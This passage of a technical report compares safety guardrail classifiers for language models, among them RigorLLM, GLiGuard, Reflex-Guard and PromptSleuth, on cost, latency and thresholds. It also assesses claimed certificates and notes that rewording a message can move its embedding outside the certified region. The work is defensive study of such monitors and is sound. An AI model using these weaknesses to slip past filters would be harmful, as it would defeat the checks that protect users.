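The word "certificate" is also too strong. One of the toxic prompts scored 0.070 with BERT, below the 0.13 threshold that supposedly covers 100% of them, so the 100% must be rounded or the curve must fit imperfectly. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold would be simpler and wouldn't depend on the curve.

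The proof covers only the steps after the encoder produces an embedding, so it doesn't certify every wording of a message. Rewording a message changes its embedding, and the proof doesn't limit by how much. If the new embedding falls outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also can't turn a failing point back into text, so a developer can't add it to the training set as a hard example. The known toxic prompts with low scores are more useful for that.

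### Work done once and work done on every message

The methods in this report put their costs in different places.

| Method | Before deployment | When the policy changes | On every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Write and check examples, then train | Relabel and retrain, unless the classifier can follow the new policy text | Nothing extra |
| Reference bank | Label examples and compute their embeddings | Relabel or replace entries | One embedding and a search |
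| Ensemble | Choose members, weights and thresholds | Update every member | Every member runs |
| Paraphrases and summaries | Choose how many to use | Nothing extra | Write each rewrite and classify it |

The one-off costs of augmentation can look large but are often small next to the cost of running a classifier. HarmAug's synthetic data took 300,000 teacher calls. A service with a million messages a day would make that many calls in about seven hours if it added the same teacher to an ensemble. Retraining can also be quick. In Kezins and colleagues' study, adapting and verifying the Llama classifier took about an hour on two consumer graphics cards. Human checking is often the bigger expense. In Chu and colleagues' study, annotators read about four unsafe variants for every one they kept.

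Augmentation can reduce the computing resources a guardrail needs if it lets a small classifier replace a large one. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of HarmAug's student model take up about 0.9 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for its teacher.

A reference bank takes little memory and little time to search. At two bytes per number, RigorLLM's bank takes up about 29 MB, compared with about 14 GB for Llama Guard, which computes the embeddings. Yuan and colleagues measured 1.02 seconds per prompt for the full system and 0.96 without kNN, so kNN added 6% to the time.

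Much of RigorLLM's remaining time probably goes on rewriting the message. With *m* paraphrases or summaries, the system makes *m* + 1 classifier calls, including one for the original. If writing one rewrite takes a time *g* and classifying one text takes *c*, doing everything in sequence takes

*m* × *g* + (*m* + 1) × *c*

Suppose *g* is 200 milliseconds and *c* is 50. With three rewrites, the total is 600 + 200 = 800 milliseconds. With nine, it is 2,300. If the hardware can process all the rewrites at once, both take about 250 milliseconds, but the amount of computation is the same and the deployer needs more hardware.

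An ensemble's latency depends on whether its members run in sequence or in parallel. Three classifiers that take 30, 50 and 400 milliseconds need 480 milliseconds in sequence but 400 in parallel, because the parallel system only has to wait for the slowest. Under the "any" rule, a system that runs them in sequence can stop at the first flag, but this saves little time on ordinary traffic because most messages are safe and every member has to check them.

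An ensemble run in parallel is also late more often than a single member. If each of three members is late for 1% of messages, independently of the others, at least one is late for about 3% of messages (1 − 0.99³). A deployer with a strict time limit has to choose whether the system blocks a message when a score is late, lets it through or classifies it without the missing score.

### Measured speeds

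The table lists published figures for systems other than cascades. Zaratiana and colleagues measured the times for Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma on the same hardware as GLiGuard.

| System | Date | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RigorLLM, three rewrites | 2024 | One NVIDIA card, named as "A6000 Ada" | 1.02 s per prompt |
| The same without kNN | 2024 | Same | 0.96 s |
| HarmAug's student | 2024 | Does not apply | 435 million parameters |
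| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | OpenAI's servers | 1.78 s, against 1.54 s for a trivial question |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 2025 | OpenAI's servers | 13.61 s, against 5.60 s |
| kNNGuard | 2026 | Relative figures | 2.7 and 10 times faster than two comparison systems |
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion parameters | May 2026 | One NVIDIA A100 | 26–73 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | May 2026 | Same | 423–486 ms |
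| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | May 2026 | Same | 85–314 ms |
| Reflex-Guard, fastest trees (LightGBM) | August 2026 | One NVIDIA T4 | 54.9 ms on average |
| Reflex-Guard, most accurate trees | August 2026 | Same | 69.8 ms on average |

Only figures from the same team and hardware are comparable. The two RigorLLM times show how much time kNN adds, and the A100 times show how GLiGuard compares with larger classifiers. GLiGuard's 26 milliseconds and Reflex-Guard's 54.9 don't show which is faster, because Reflex-Guard ran on a T4, a much slower card than the A100, and the test messages were different. kNNGuard's ratios depend on the two systems chosen for comparison.

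Even the A100 comparison depends on how many tokens each classifier generates. GLiGuard is up to 16.6 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard but only 3.3 to 4.3 times faster than ShieldGemma, which has more than three times as many parameters. ShieldGemma answers with a single token, while Qwen3Guard uses several. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was no faster on short messages than the 8-billion one, which also suggests that the number of tokens matters more than model size. A deployer who needs only the safe or unsafe label could probably save much of the time by stopping Qwen3Guard once it has generated the label.

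Processing messages in batches raises the total rate but delays each result. On 256-token messages, GLiGuard handled 34 per second one at a time and 253 per second in batches of 16. Each batch therefore took about 63 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a single message.

*Reflex-Guard* pairs a recall of 95.9% with a delay of 37.6 milliseconds in its abstract, but these figures belong to different versions of the system. The recall comes from the most accurate version, which took 69.8 milliseconds. The delay is for the version with the fastest trees and includes only the embedding and classification steps. The whole process took that version 54.9 milliseconds on average. (Another table in the paper gives 52.9 and 65.2 milliseconds, with the most accurate version as the faster of the two.) The slowest 1% of requests took at least 285 milliseconds with the fastest trees and 464 with the most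 accurate ones. The comparison times for Llama Guard 2 and another defence come from earlier publications, so they don't establish how much faster Reflex-Guard is.

The paper also ranks systems by an efficiency score, which is 100 times recall divided by log₂(delay in milliseconds + 1). The score ignores false alarms, so a filter that blocked every message in 1 millisecond would score 100, about six times the 16.8 of the best real system.

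For services that call an outside model, price matters as well as delay. Wang and colleagues list a 2025 price of $0.80 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1-mini. At that price, checking a million messages with 1,000 tokens of input each would cost $800 before output charges.

### Choosing between missed harm and false alarms

GLiGuard shows that catching more harm can reduce accuracy on borderline messages, even when it adds almost no time. In a single pass, the model produces a safe or unsafe label, a list of harm categories and a list of jailbreak strategies. Zaratiana and colleagues compared several ways of combining these outputs, all using the "any" rule. The table gives F1 scores on prompts.

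| Flag the prompt if GLiGuard finds | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | OpenAI's test set | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe label | 93.4 | 95.8 | 73.0 | 87.0 |
| An unsafe label or a harm category | 97.7 | 99.0 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| Any of the three | 98.7 | 99.3 | 66.9 | 87.3 |

Flagging more prompts raises the score on the first two test sets, which consist largely of plainly harmful prompts, but lowers it on OpenAI's set, which has many borderline ones. The average barely changes. The team made the middle rule the default because it had the best average on these same test sets, so its 0.7-point lead may be partly luck.

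The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a classifier's scores are reliable probabilities, the threshold that minimises the expected harm is

threshold = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it is 1/21, or about 0.05. Most guardrail classifiers need calibration before this formula works.

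A deployer can also use labelled messages to compare two thresholds. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, the BERT classifier from Kezins and colleagues' study would miss 14 of them and wrongly flag about 594 safe messages at a threshold of 0.48. At 0.13, it would miss none but wrongly flag about 5,841. The lower threshold adds about 375 false alarms for each additional unsafe message it catches, so it makes sense only if a miss is more than about 375 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be higher if unsafe messages were rarer, as in the earlier example with a million messages.

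With a tight time limit, the best choice is usually a small encoder trained on augmented data, because augmentation adds work only before deployment. GLiGuard's times on an A100 suggest that such a classifier can check a 1,000-token message in under 100 milliseconds. Rewriting each message with a language model would rarely fit within the limit. The deployer should measure response times for the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average.

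If the policy changes often, a classifier that reads the policy text is a better starting point, with a reference bank for urgent corrections. The developer can add the corrected examples to the training set the next time they retrain the classifier. GLiGuard takes its category names as input, which might make it suitable, but its paper leaves tests on other sets of categories to future work.

When one miss could do serious damage, a deployer can justify a low threshold and a cascade whose second classifier uses different information from the first. A long delay may also be acceptable before a rare and serious action. PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini takes 13.6 seconds, which is too long for a chat but might be reasonable before an AI agent transfers money.
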